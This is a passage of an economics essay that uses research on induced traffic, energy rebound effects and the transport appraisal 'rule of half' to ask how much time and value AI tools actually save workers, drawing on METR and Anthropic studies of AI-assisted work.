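Roads and traffic might grow together because traffic leads governments to build roads. Robert Cervero, an American planning researcher, found evidence of this in California, where every 10% increase in traffic went with a 3% increase in road capacity, according to *Induced Travel Studies Inducing Bad Investments* in Access Magazine. In the same research, he still found that new capacity attracted traffic. He also thought that data for whole counties were the wrong evidence for travel on particular roads, and that transport corridors were a better unit to study.

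Duranton and Turner set out to isolate the effect of roads on traffic, using data on interstate highways, the American motorway network, in 228 metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. They estimated

$$\ln Q = a + \rho \ln R + \text{controls} + \text{error}$$

where $\rho$ is the percentage by which driving on interstates rises when their total lane length rises by 1%. Comparing cities with one another, and allowing for population and geography, gave a $\rho$ of 0.86. But cities with many highways may differ from other cities in ways that the controls miss. Duranton and Turner therefore also compared changes within each city from one decade to the next, which removes anything permanent about a place, such as a local habit of driving everywhere. This gave 1.00.

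A city's traffic and its roads might still grow together because of some third factor, such as a local boom. To account for this, the researchers used three old maps, which showed a 1947 plan for the interstate network, the main railway lines of 1898, and the routes of expeditions that explored the country between 1835 and 1850. Modern highways often follow these lines, but traffic in 1993 could not have influenced, for example, the route an explorer chose from San Antonio to El Paso in 1849. The researchers predicted each city's highways from the maps, then measured how driving varied with the predicted highways alone.

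The method works only if the old routes affect modern driving solely through highways. The 1947 plan deliberately connected large cities, so the analysis has to control for population. Using all three maps together gave an estimate of 1.03, which Duranton and Turner consider their most defensible figure. Used one at a time, the maps gave 1.10 for the plan, 1.03 for the railways and 0.75 for the expeditions, so it is fair to describe the result as close to one, but not as exactly one.

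They also estimated where the new traffic came from. Lorries accounted for 19% to 29% of it, extra driving by households already in the city for 9% to 39%, and people moving to the city for 5% to 21%. They were surprised that at most 10% was diverted from other roads.

An elasticity of one means that a city with 10% more highway gets 10% more highway driving, so its lanes are as busy as before. Even so, new highways would not explain most of the growth in American traffic. Interstate driving in the average metropolitan area more than doubled between 1983 and 2003, while lane length grew by 12%.

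Later studies mostly find a large effect, but their estimates of its size differ. Metz's book cites a study of the 545 largest European cities that also found an elasticity close to one. It also cites a 2021 review in which long-run estimates ranged from 0.16 to 1.39. After the government widened the M25, the motorway around London, traffic rose by up to 23% within three years and speeds did not improve, according to VTPI's summary of a study by Metz.

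Results can differ considerably from road to road. On the A3 at Hindhead, south-west of London, weekday traffic rose by 59% north of a new tunnel. The scheme's benefit-cost ratio was 2.2 against a forecast of 2.0, mainly because more drivers than expected used the faster road, according to the *Post Opening Project Evaluation A3 Hindhead*. On a widened section of the A14 near Kettering, both traffic growth and time savings fell short of the forecast, and the scheme was not on track to deliver its expected value, according to National Highways' *A14 Kettering Bypass junction 7 to 9, five-year post-opening evaluation* (2024). Whether extra traffic increases a road's benefit or wipes it out depends on whether the road has room for it.

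### The hedge trimmer

Metz restated the case against time savings in 2017. Mackie, Batley and Worsley, three transport economists at Leeds, replied in *Valuing transport investments based on travel time savings* (2018). They dispute the facts Metz cites, the inference he draws from them, and the alternative he proposes.

They cite a commission on travel demand, which found that time spent travelling had been falling over the previous decade. They add that many things besides roads affect the average. People take more holidays abroad, which the National Travel Survey doesn't count, and vans deliver shopping that people used to fetch by car. A total that stays level for 30 years may therefore reflect several forces that happen to offset one another. In a 2024 book, Metz puts the average at about 370 hours and still calls it relatively invariant. Goodwin is more cautious in *The Influence of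 Technologies and Lifestyle on the Value of Time*, a 2019 paper for the International Transport Forum, writing that faster travel leaves total travel time little changed "in some analyses but not in all".

Mackie and colleagues argue that even if travel time were constant, this would only reflect how strongly people respond to speed. Let $\tau$ be the time a mile takes and $D$ the number of miles a person travels in a year, so that total travel time is $D\tau$. If the elasticity of distance with respect to time per mile is −1, then $D = T/\tau$ for some fixed number of hours $T$. When the time per mile falls by 10%, the person travels 11% further and spends the same total time travelling. With an elasticity of −0.5, total travel time would instead fall by about 5%. Mackie and colleagues think the size of the elasticity could easily be well below one on roads between cities and above one within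 cities, where people have more ways to change their plans.

Their main point is that saved time has value even when people spend it on more of the same activity. Someone who buys an electric hedge trimmer to save time and effort may spend some of the saved time trimming more hedge, but the trimmer was still worth buying. A diary of their gardening might show no time saved, but they could have taken the time off and preferred to trim more hedge, so the extra hedge must be worth at least as much to them as the time.

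With an elasticity of −1, it is possible to calculate the gain. The first few extra miles are worth almost the old time per mile to the traveller and the last are worth only the new one. Adding up what the traveller gains as the time per mile falls from $\tau_0$ to $\tau_1$ gives

$$\text{gain} = \int_{\tau_1}^{\tau_0} \frac{T}{\tau}\, d\tau = T \ln\frac{\tau_0}{\tau_1}$$

If someone travels for 385 hours a year and their speed rises by 60%, they gain the equivalent of 385 × ln 1.6, or 181 hours a year, even if they spend just as much time travelling. This example illustrates the principle and isn't an estimate for British roads, because rising incomes also lengthened people's journeys. Anthropic's growth calculation uses the same logarithm and also holds time shares constant. A finding that workers still spend as much time on the tasks they delegate would therefore not, by itself, count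 against the forecast.

Metz had already answered part of this defence in 2008, arguing that people also enjoy moving about, so some of a longer trip's value may come from the journey itself. If so, the time savings would overstate what the new destination is worth. But travellers benefit from that enjoyment too, so the total benefit need not be any smaller.

A more serious difficulty is that the hedge trimmer comparison holds only if the trimmer stays fast. Metz's travellers did get faster, since they went 60% further in the same time. But in the cities Duranton and Turner studied, traffic grew in proportion to the road, which suggests drivers ended up at roughly their old speed. Existing drivers then gain little from the new lanes, as do new drivers, for whom driving at that speed was only just worthwhile. According to an abstract by Duranton and Turner, an earlier version of the study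 concluded that, without congestion charges, America already had more road than was optimal. The comparison is therefore a good answer to Metz but doesn't deal with congestion.

### What an appraisal should measure

Metz wants appraisals to estimate a road's eventual effects, such as changes in where people live and work and in land values. Mackie and colleagues agree that decision-makers need to know who benefits and where, but object that this is very hard to estimate. They judge that attempts to predict the effects of large projects on GDP and employment have been an order of magnitude more uncertain than the existing method. Metz's best examples come from London, where land is so scarce that its price absorbs much of the benefit. Elsewhere, the benefit spreads more widely. A model of land and jobs would also still need values for time, reliability and comfort, because these determine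 how easy a place is to reach.

There was less disagreement about behaviour by the time Metz and Worsley debated the question in the magazine *Local Transport Today* (*Transport appraisal*, 2021). The magazine introduced the debate by saying it was widely accepted that time savings ultimately change what people do and where development happens. Metz wanted to measure those changes, while Tom Worsley, a former economist at the Department for Transport, argued that the current method was theoretically sound. That year the department wrote in a rail plan, quoted in Metz's book, that people had used better transport links to reach a wider range of jobs and leisure, and had not reduced their total travel time.

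The 2024 book restates the objection by separating real time savings from notional ones. If a faster road opens from A to B, a traveller who still goes to B arrives earlier, which is a real saving. Another traveller continues to C, where the shops are better, and spends as long travelling as before. An economist can credit this traveller with a notional saving equal to the time they would have saved by stopping at B, because going to C must be worth at least that much more to them. Someone who used to stay at home and now drives to B spends more time travelling, but appraisers by convention credit that person with half the saving. Metz accepts that one can argue for notional savings, but objects that nobody can observe them. He also doubts that surveys about the next journey can measure the value of a road that will last for decades.

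The time saved on a trip is a poor predictor of how people will spend their time, and by 2021 even defenders of the appraisal method were not relying on it for that. It is a much better approximation of the benefit to the traveller, provided that the trip stays faster. However, Goodwin notes that a faster road can raise land prices, so that landowners end up with gains that the appraisal had credited to drivers.

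The same goes for the insurance analyst who now drafts three reports in the time one used to take. A survey of working hours would show no time saved, but the analyst or the firm could still be better off.

### Road space and computing capacity

The evidence on congestion applies less well to AI than the rest of the road evidence. A driver who joins a busy motorway pays for fuel and puts up with the delay, but pays nothing for the extra delay to everyone behind. Road space is scarce and mostly free to use, so queues ration it, as prices would elsewhere. Duranton and Turner found that neither more roads nor more public transport was likely to relieve congestion, which left charging drivers as the main remedy. London, Stockholm and Singapore charge drivers, but most cities don't, and Metz attributes some of the reluctance to concern that charges would be unfair to people on low incomes.

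AI companies charge for computing capacity, either by subscription or by the amount of text a customer processes, so more use gives them both a reason to expand and the money to do it. One firm's extra requests may slow another's for a while, because chips and electricity for new data centres take time to arrive, but nothing in this arrangement pushes speeds back to where they started. In this respect AI is more like the hedge trimmer than the motorway, and there is no reason to expect its use to rise in proportion to computing capacity.

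AI use is priced imperfectly. With a flat monthly subscription, another request costs the user nothing until a usage limit applies, and at work the employer usually pays while the employee decides what to ask for. Some extra use will therefore be worth less than it costs to provide. Colleagues' reading time may be the closer equivalent of the unpriced motorway, because an analyst who sends them three reports instead of one pays nothing for the extra time they spend reading.

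## How much of an efficiency gain is taken back by extra use?

Energy economists have long studied a close relative of induced traffic. Someone who replaces an old car with a fuel-efficient one may drive further because each mile costs less, and then saves less petrol than the old mileage would suggest. The *rebound effect* is the share of the expected saving that disappears in this way:

$$\text{rebound} = \frac{\text{expected saving} - \text{actual saving}}{\text{expected saving}}$$

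The expected saving is what people would save if their use didn't change. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, which a better model should cut to 90. If extra use brings the total back up to 91, one of the ten kilowatt-hours of expected saving is lost to extra use, so the rebound is 10%. At 100% there is no saving left, and above that consumption is higher than before the improvement, which economists call backfire.

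*Direct rebound* is extra use of the thing that became cheaper to run. *Indirect rebound* is the energy used when people spend the savings on something else. UKERC's *An assessment of the evidence for economy-wide energy savings* gives the example of a family that insulates its loft and puts the money it saves towards an overseas holiday. *Economy-wide rebound* includes both, plus effects that spread through markets. For example, if efficient cars reduce American demand for oil, the world price falls and people elsewhere burn more.

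### From Jevons to modern estimates

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would lead British industry to burn more coal, because people would find more uses for cheaper power. Modern studies of households mostly find a much smaller effect. Gillingham and colleagues selected the studies of petrol, driving and electricity with the most reliable methods. These imply a direct rebound (the share of the expected saving lost to extra use) of 5% to 40%, with most estimates between 5% and 25%. Counting what people do with the money they save usually brings the total to between 20% and 40%.

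Estimates depend on what has improved and what the study measures. In one field experiment that Gillingham and colleagues describe, households that received more efficient washing machines did only slightly more washing. In a Mexican replacement programme, electricity use rose after people swapped their old air conditioners for efficient ones. But the new air conditioners may also have been quieter, so efficiency may not explain all of the extra use. A table from CREDS, a British research centre on energy demand, lists rebounds for car travel from about 10% to 83%. The lowest counts only the extra distance people drive, while the highest counts carbon emissions and includes indirect effects.

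Economy-wide figures are larger and much less certain. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*. The average rebound was 58% in the 21 studies that used computer models of whole economies, and 71% in the 12 that used other methods. They conclude that rebound may erode more than half of the expected energy savings. Gillingham and colleagues do not expect the total to exceed 60% in most cases. They offer that figure as reassurance and Brockway and colleagues offer theirs as a warning, so the two reviews are closer than their tone suggests.

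Neither average deserves much weight by itself. When modellers varied their assumptions, the results ranged from about 12% to over 200%. Models of Scotland gave more than 100% and models of the whole United Kingdom about 30%, largely because Scotland exports so much electricity to England and Wales. One statistical study of 40 regions estimated the rebound at −2,716% for Brazil and 636% for Indonesia, which Brockway and colleagues call rather implausible. Energy use and energy efficiency have both grown for a century, but economic growth would have raised energy use anyway, and historical data don't show how much energy would have been used without the efficiency gains. Steve Sorrell, one of the reviewers, advises stressing the uncertainty and testing several values instead of picking one low number, in the Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding Energy Efficiency Rebound*.

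### When do total hours go up?

The formula applies to working time as well as energy. Suppose a consultancy writes ten reports a month at two hours each, and AI cuts the time to one hour, including checking. If the consultancy still writes ten reports, it saves ten hours a month. Each extra report uses up one of those hours, so if it writes twenty, it saves no time.

| Reports a month | Hours spent | Hours saved | Rebound in hours |
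|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 50% |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 30 | 30 | −10 | 200% |

Which row applies depends on how strongly demand responds. Let $\tau$ be the hours each report takes, $q$ the number of reports, and $H = q\tau$ the total hours. Let $\varepsilon$ be the elasticity of demand, here the percentage by which $q$ rises when $\tau$ falls by 1%. Then for a small change

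$$\frac{dH}{H} = \frac{dq}{q} + \frac{d\tau}{\tau} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{d\tau}{\tau}$$

When $\tau$ falls, total hours rise only if demand is elastic, meaning that $\varepsilon$ is greater than one. The rebound from a small saving equals $\varepsilon$, so if the elasticity is 0.5, extra use takes back half the saving.

That shortcut fails for savings as large as those Anthropic reported. If the elasticity stays constant while the work becomes $s$ times faster, the number of reports grows by a factor of $s^{\varepsilon}$, and

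$$\text{rebound} = \frac{s^{\varepsilon}-1}{s-1}$$

With an elasticity of 0.5, the rebound is 41% when the work becomes twice as fast and 31% when it becomes five times as fast. With an elasticity of 1.5, the rebound is 183% and 255%, respectively. With an elasticity of one, it is 100% however much faster the work becomes.

Clients respond to the price of a report and may not know or care how long it took to write. If drafting is half the cost of a report and the rest is interviews and data, a 10% cut in drafting time lowers the price by 5% at most. Sales would then have to grow by more than 10% before total drafting hours rose, which requires a price elasticity of demand above two. Total hours spent on a task are therefore less likely to rise when the task is a small part of the product's cost.

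### Time rebound and the washing machine

Binswanger (2001), in *Technological progress and sustainable development*, argues that people who plan around efficiency gains tend to overestimate the savings because they often ignore how behaviour changes in response. His criticism concerned energy and other resources, but it applies equally to estimates of hours saved. The phrase "time rebound" can be confusing because Sorrell, Gatersleben and Druckman (2020), in *The limits of energy sufficiency*, use "time-use rebound" for the energy people consume during the time they have freed. They conclude that working fewer hours should reduce a person's energy use, but by proportionately less than it reduces hours and income. For AI, the more useful quantity is the share of the saved time that goes back into the same task.

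The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in 1983 that household appliances had removed much of the drudgery from American housework without reducing the time it took, because standards rose. *Less Work For Mother?*, in Invention & Technology, reports that housewives spent an average of 5.8 hours a week on laundry in 1925 and 6.2 hours in 1964, although about half of households could use an electric washing machine by 1941. Families changed their sheets and underwear more often, and men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so whole shirts had to be washed. By the 1980s the average housewife was washing roughly ten times the weight of laundry that the previous generation had.

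Taken at face value, the laundry hours imply a rebound slightly above 100%, but they exaggerate the rebound for laundry as a whole because they count only the housewife's work. Many households, including some very poor ones, had employed a laundress or used a commercial laundry, and the electric washer brought that work back into the home. Some of the housewife's extra hours therefore replaced hours that the laundress no longer worked.

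Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, tested the broader claim with time diaries from thousands of housewives. Their housework, including childcare and shopping, fell by only about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965. Changes in their education and in the number and age of their children could account for the whole decline. Many economists had thought the decline was far larger because they relied on an earlier estimate of around 42 hours. Ramey traced part of that estimate to a misread table in a 1917 dissertation. The table gave 102 hours a week as the combined work of everyone in the household, including servants, while the housewives themselves worked 56.

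Then, between 1965 and 1975, housewives' hours fell by eight a week. Family size and education explain only about one of those hours, and laundry and clothing care made up three of the other seven. Ramey wonders whether frozen dinners, dishwashers and polyester saved more time than the washing machine had, and mentions the contraceptive pill and the women's movement as other possible causes. A researcher who measured the rebound in 1964 would have concluded that laundry always expands to fill the time available, and the fall in hours over the next decade would have disproved it.

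Other researchers dispute Cowan's account more directly. *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004) responds to Bittman, Rice and Wajcman, whose comparison of households suggested that owning more equipment added to housework. It objects that differences between households are not evidence of change over time. A family with four children has more washing to do and more reason to buy a dryer, so the dryer need not have caused the extra washing. *Housework now takes much less time* uses original diaries that the US Department of Agriculture collected to study rural American women over 85 years. It finds that time spent cooking and cleaning continued to fall, partly offset by more time spent on childcare and shopping.

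Some of the disagreement is therefore about how broadly to define the task. An hour that moves from cooking to childcare is a saving if the task being measured is cooking, but part of the rebound if it is housework as a whole. Office work has the same ambiguity, since an hour saved on drafting may go into preparing slides about the draft.

Ramey does not find it paradoxical that hours of unpaid work at home stayed flat before 1965. In a standard economic model, cheaper appliances can raise, lower or leave unchanged those hours relative to hours of paid work. The result depends on how easily machines can replace labour in the home, so a labour-saving machine does not necessarily reduce the time people spend on the work.

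### A rebound in hours can be a gain in output

If people respond to an efficiency gain by using more energy, a government that wants to burn less coal loses part of the expected saving. Similarly, a consultant who hoped to be home by five loses the time saved if she has to write twenty reports instead of ten. But the consultancy has doubled its output without any extra hours, and if clients pay for the additional reports, they may be the gain that a growth forecast is meant to predict.

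Even in energy policy, Gillingham and colleagues consider rebound a benefit unless the extra use severely harms others, for example through pollution. People who run a more efficient air conditioner for longer are more comfortable. Gillingham and colleagues think policies designed to prevent rebound are likely to make people worse off, and that a proper assessment would count the comfort as well as the electricity.

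The growth formula behind Anthropic's forecast holds the share of time spent on each task constant. If people's total hours don't change, the forecast already assumes a 100% rebound, meaning that all the time AI saves on a task goes into doing more of that task. A lower rebound would make the forecast smaller.

The size of the rebound depends on how easily tasks can substitute for one another. In Cunningham's example, a task that takes up a tenth of a person's working time becomes five times faster. If tasks cannot substitute for one another, the time spent on the faster task shrinks from 10% of the day to about 2%, which is almost no rebound. With an elasticity of substitution of two, it grows to about 36% of the day, a rebound of around 420%. Someone who looked only at hours saved would prefer the first case, although it adds less than a quarter as much output as the second. The comparison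 assumes that all the freed time goes into useful work.

The same rebound in use can raise one measure of benefit and lower another, so forecasters need to specify whether they are measuring hours, output or welfare. When a household replaced its laundress with a washing machine, for example, it had cleaner sheets, but the housewife had more work to do and the laundress's wages no longer counted towards GDP.

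### How elastic is demand for work that AI speeds up?

Economists know much less about this elasticity than about the one for petrol, and the energy figures are a poor substitute. Gillingham and colleagues warn against applying them even from one country to another. People also use energy mostly in combination with other things, which limits how much more they want when it becomes cheaper. Some office work has a similar limit. A company files one set of annual accounts however quickly it can prepare them, so the elasticity for such work is close to zero and nearly all the hours stay saved. Demand for translation may be more elastic, since a manufacturer that used to pay for its manuals in two languages might order them in twelve if the cost fell far enough. Cunningham's guess that people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise do suggests that demand for some tasks is fairly elastic, but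 it isn't a numerical estimate.

Counting tasks before and after a firm adopts AI would help if the tasks stayed the same. But a report written with AI may be longer or worse than the old one, and the count would then compare unlike things, as the comparison of old and new air conditioners in Mexico did. A count taken in a firm's first year with AI may also be too early, because the firm may still be selling the same reports to the same clients. As with induced traffic, long-run elasticities are probably larger than short-run ones, though researchers can measure the short-run ones more reliably.

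Sorrell's advice to test several values is therefore useful here too. If a task becomes five times faster, an elasticity of 0.5 would cut the total hours spent on it to 45% of their old level, while an elasticity of 1.5 would raise them to 224%.

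## What is a task worth if it is done only because AI made it cheap?

Suppose the consultancy that cut its time per report from two hours to one now writes thirty reports a month instead of ten. It spends thirty hours a month on reports, up from twenty, so a count of hours saved would show a loss of ten. The consultancy could have kept writing ten reports and saved ten hours, so the extra twenty reports must be worth at least an hour each. They must also be worth less than two hours each, because the consultancy wrote none of them when a report took that long.

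### The rule of half

Transport appraisers have the same problem with trips that people make only because a road has become faster. They solve it with *consumer surplus*, which is the most money or time users would give up for something, minus what they actually give up. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts* (2025) gives the example of a traveller who will make a journey only if it takes 20 minutes or less, so the journey is worth 20 minutes of their time. If it takes 15 minutes, the traveller has a surplus of five minutes, and a scheme that cuts the journey to 12 minutes adds three more.

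The consultancy could rank every report it might write by the hours of other work it would give up to have it. Plotting those hours against the number of reports gives a demand curve, which falls from two hours at the tenth report to one hour at the thirtieth. Each of the ten old reports now takes an hour less, a gain of ten hours. If the curve is a straight line, the twenty new reports are worth an average of an hour and a half each. Each takes an hour to write, so the gain is half an hour per report, or ten hours for all twenty. The total gain from the old and new reports is therefore 20 hours.

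With $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$ for the old and new time per report, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ for the old and new number of reports, the calculation is

$$\text{benefit} = (\tau_0-\tau_1)\,q_0 + \tfrac12(\tau_0-\tau_1)(q_1-q_0) = \tfrac12(\tau_0-\tau_1)(q_0+q_1)$$

This is the *rule of half*: an extra trip, or an extra report, is worth on average half the saving that prompted it. Counting only the ten original reports would put the benefit at 10 hours. Counting all thirty, which would have taken 60 hours without AI and took 30 with it, would put the benefit at 30. Estimates based on records of AI use tend towards the higher figure, because the records list the tasks people do now and not the ones they did before.

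### When the rule of half fails

The straight line is a guess about reports that nobody has yet considered writing. Suppose that demand has the same elasticity at every point. For a halving of the time to triple the number of reports, the elasticity has to be about 1.6, and the demand curve then sags below the straight line. The benefit is the area to the left of the curve between the two time costs:

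$$\int_1^2 10\left(\frac{2}{\tau}\right)^{1.585} d\tau \approx 17.1 \text{ hours}$$

The rule of half therefore overstates the benefit by about 17%. The error grows quickly with the size of the saving. For a task that becomes five times faster, like the average task in Anthropic's November 2025 sample, the rule's estimate is about 50% too high if the elasticity is one, and almost double the true figure if it is 1.5. The Department for Transport adds that some demand curves bend the other way along part of their length, where the rule understates the benefit.

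Nellthorp and Hyman (2001), in *Alternatives to the Rule of a Half in Matrix-Based Appraisal*, found that the rule's error usually stays within 10% as long as both the cost of a trip and the number of trips change by less than a third. Both changes are larger than that in the consultancy example. They are also larger in the paper's own example of a new estuary crossing, where an 80% fall in the cost of a trip raises the number of trips from 1,000 to almost 6,500. On the exponential demand curve the paper uses, the rule overstates the benefit of the crossing by about 28%.

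Their remedy is to apply the rule in stages. If the consultancy would write about 16 reports a month at an hour and a half each, the rule gives 6.4 hours of benefit for the first half-hour cut and 11.4 for the second. The sum is 17.9 hours, much closer to 17.1. The Department for Transport recommends one intermediate point for cost changes of up to 70%, and three for larger ones.

The benefit of a new tram line is harder to estimate, because there is no old cost to start from. Nellthorp and Hyman suggest running the traffic model at higher and higher imaginary costs until hardly anybody would take the tram. In their example, 268 people use it when a trip costs about £5 in time and money, 78 would at £7, and 19 at £9. Adding up the benefit calculated between each cost and the next gave a total about 11% above the exact one.

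Cunningham suggests a test that a firm could run: add an artificial delay to each task, such as five minutes of CAPTCHAs, and see which tasks people drop. Tasks dropped over a five-minute delay were not worth much more than the time and effort they already took.

### Three measures of uplift

In a note of May 2026, METR reached a parallel result for AI, where *uplift* is the factor by which AI raises a person's productivity. It distinguishes three measures:

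- *Uplift on old tasks* is how many times longer the work people did before AI would take without it than with it.
- *Uplift on new tasks* is the same ratio for the work they do now that AI is available.
- *Uplift in value* is how many times more valuable a person's total work is with AI than without it.

Under some simplifying assumptions,

$$\text{uplift on old tasks} \le \text{uplift in value} \le \text{uplift on new tasks}$$

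The old-task measure understates the benefit of AI because it leaves out what people gain by shifting time to work that AI has made faster. The new-task measure overstates it by assuming that, without AI, people would have done all their current tasks by hand. METR credits these inequalities to the economist Konüs, who derived them in 1924 for the cost of living. Statisticians who price last year's shopping basket overstate inflation, because shoppers switch to whatever has become relatively cheap.

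METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and *pull requests* (proposed changes to a program's code). Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour. AI doubles the speed of writing pull requests but not documents, and the engineer still spends four hours on each type of work. METR values the day at the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so a day that produces only one of the two is worth nothing. In a more extreme version, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

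| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Day without AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| Day with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | 8 hours ÷ 6 hours, or +33% | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours, or +67% |
| Uplift in value | √32 ÷ √16, or +41% | √16 ÷ √3.2, or +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 12 hours ÷ 8 hours, or +50% | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours, or +200% |

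The midpoint of the two outer figures, the analogue of the rule of half, is 41.7% when pull requests become twice as fast, which is almost exactly right. When they become five times as fast, the midpoint is 133%, which is too high, and the outer figures are too far apart to be very informative on their own.

The resemblance to transport appraisal is also mathematical. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), a mathematical companion to the note, shows that when people can take their spare time as leisure, the gain from a faster task is the area beside its demand curve. Multiplying the time saved per task by the old quantity understates this gain, giving 10 hours for the consultancy, while multiplying it by the new quantity overstates it, giving 30. Hulten's theorem, which amounts to assuming an elasticity of one, gives 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 hours, which is too low because the consultancy's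 demand for reports is more elastic.

The proof of the inequalities assumes that a worker chooses tasks to get the most value out of the day and knows how much AI speeds up each one. It also assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. The philosopher Toby Ord criticised METR's assumptions about how people value their work, according to the Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI. METR's economists replied that the main point holds under broader assumptions.

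The requirement that workers know where AI helps is the one most likely to fail. Suppose the engineer in METR's example wrongly believes that AI speeds up documents as well as pull requests, and so fills the day with six documents and four pull requests. Uplift on the new tasks is then only 25%, compared with 33% on the old ones, and the value of the day rises by just 22%, less than either. METR acknowledges that mistakes of this kind can reverse the ordering. Time spent learning a tool for later work can also reverse it. There is also no agreed way to say where one task ends and another begins.

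### Cadillac tasks

METR's economists use the term *Cadillac task* for something a person does only because AI has made it quick, and whose value is much less than that of the time it would once have taken. Cunningham explains the name by comparing AI to a change that lowers the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota, instead of making all cars cheaper. Someone who would have bought the Toyota gets a better car, but the benefit to them is less than the original difference in price.

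Cunningham also imagines spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand. The new-task measure counts this as 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, while the old-task measure shows almost no change because hardly anyone spends eight hours a day on literature reviews. The choice to do the review shows only that it is worth more than five minutes and less than eight hours. The rule of half would put the gain at about four hours, but that is a guess about the shape of the demand curve over a range where nobody has observed demand.

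Cunningham and Whitfill draw the demand for a Cadillac task as an L: people do almost none of it until the time cost is very low, and then they do a great deal. With this curve, the new-task measure can overstate the gain by any factor. Nellthorp and Hyman warn that this shape may also defeat their own remedy of adding intermediate points. One of the two METR economists began building personal apps only when an AI model could produce a working one at the first attempt. Cutting months of effort to minutes felt like an enormous gain, but earlier tools had also reduced the effort and the economist still hadn't built any. The METR economists suggest that such tasks may help explain why workers report being two to ten times as productive while growth in GDP and TFP remains modest.

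In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton come closer to measuring what the extra work is worth, using a field experiment on an online job market. They report that employers who were randomly offered an AI-written first draft of a job advertisement spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of matches between employers and workers did not rise. The additional advertisements came from employers who were less serious about hiring, as one would expect if the small effort of writing an advertisement had been enough to deter them. Under the rule of half, those employers would still be counted as gaining half the saving on each extra post, but the time jobseekers wasted on the advertisements would be left out.

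### Is Anthropic's estimate too high or too low?

METR thinks Anthropic's growth forecast is more likely to be an overestimate than a lower bound, because people also change what they do within a single category of task. One might expect a lower bound because the forecast weights each time saving by the old tasks' share of working time.

Suppose an insurance analyst spends ten hours a week preparing documents, which the O*NET catalogue treats as one task. Nine hours go on reports that AI can't speed up, and one goes on routine summaries that AI makes five times faster. The analyst starts writing many more summaries and fewer reports in the same ten hours. The chat transcripts contain only summaries, so Anthropic's method applies the fivefold speed-up to all ten hours and estimates a saving of eight hours a week. On the analyst's old mix of work, AI would have saved 48 minutes. METR notes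 that with enough switching of this kind, an arbitrarily high speed-up on the tasks in the transcripts is compatible with an arbitrarily small uplift in value. Even without switching, selection also inflates the estimate, because people are more likely to open a chat when they expect it to save them a lot of time.

The Windfall Trust finds METR's examples of translating a paragraph and writing a memo from source material unconvincing. Chatbots can do both from start to finish, and the Trust argues in its newsletter that O*NET tasks are already too narrow for much switching to happen within them. That objection is fair for translation but less persuasive for memos, because the O*NET entry METR has in mind also covers invoices, letters and financial statements, and a secretary could easily shift time between these documents.

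Neither argument is backed by a measurement. The old weights make the estimate too low if people have moved towards the categories that AI speeds up, while switching between tasks within a category makes the estimate too high. To find out which effect is larger, someone would have to record what workers did before they had AI, in more detail than a catalogue of occupations provides.

### What workers report

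Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported being three times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways, including how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI and how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would need to hire. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. If these self-reports are accurate, the gain in value is between a fifth and a half of the gain in speed.

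The gap is in the direction the theory predicts, but METR expected it to be larger. If an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the academic is 3.9 times as fast by the new-task measure, even if nobody visits the website. Either such cases are rarer than METR supposed, or respondents found it hard to distinguish value from speed.

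There are good reasons to distrust the size of the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and many of the other respondents came from its staff's networks. Two of the value questions should have produced nearly equivalent answers but did not. METR also examined the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and is confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR had previously found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up, and knowing this may have made its employees' estimates more accurate or led them to overcorrect.

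For a METR study published in February 2026, a researcher analysed 5,305 transcripts that seven of the organisation's technical staff had produced in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of each session. The researcher divided that estimate by the time the person had been active, counted in ten-minute windows. The estimated speedups for the seven people ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. The person with the highest speedup typically ran more than two agents at once.

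The researcher calls these figures a soft upper bound on the true gain. The transcripts leave out meetings and everything else people do without the agent, so someone who is four times as fast for half the day and no faster for the other half is only 2.5 times as fast overall. The model's time estimates were also longer than people's own in most of the 34 sessions used to check them. Some of the work would not have been done at all without AI. One staff member labelled eight pull requests and judged this to be true of three and a half of them, which accounted for about 47% of the time the eight would have taken by hand. This is a very small sample, but it shows how much a few optional projects can raise a measure of time saved.

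Anthropic (2025) found a smaller share among its own staff. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, this is roughly 16% of all their work. The additional work included interactive dashboards, documentation, extra testing and experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to respond.

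### Can optional work be valuable?

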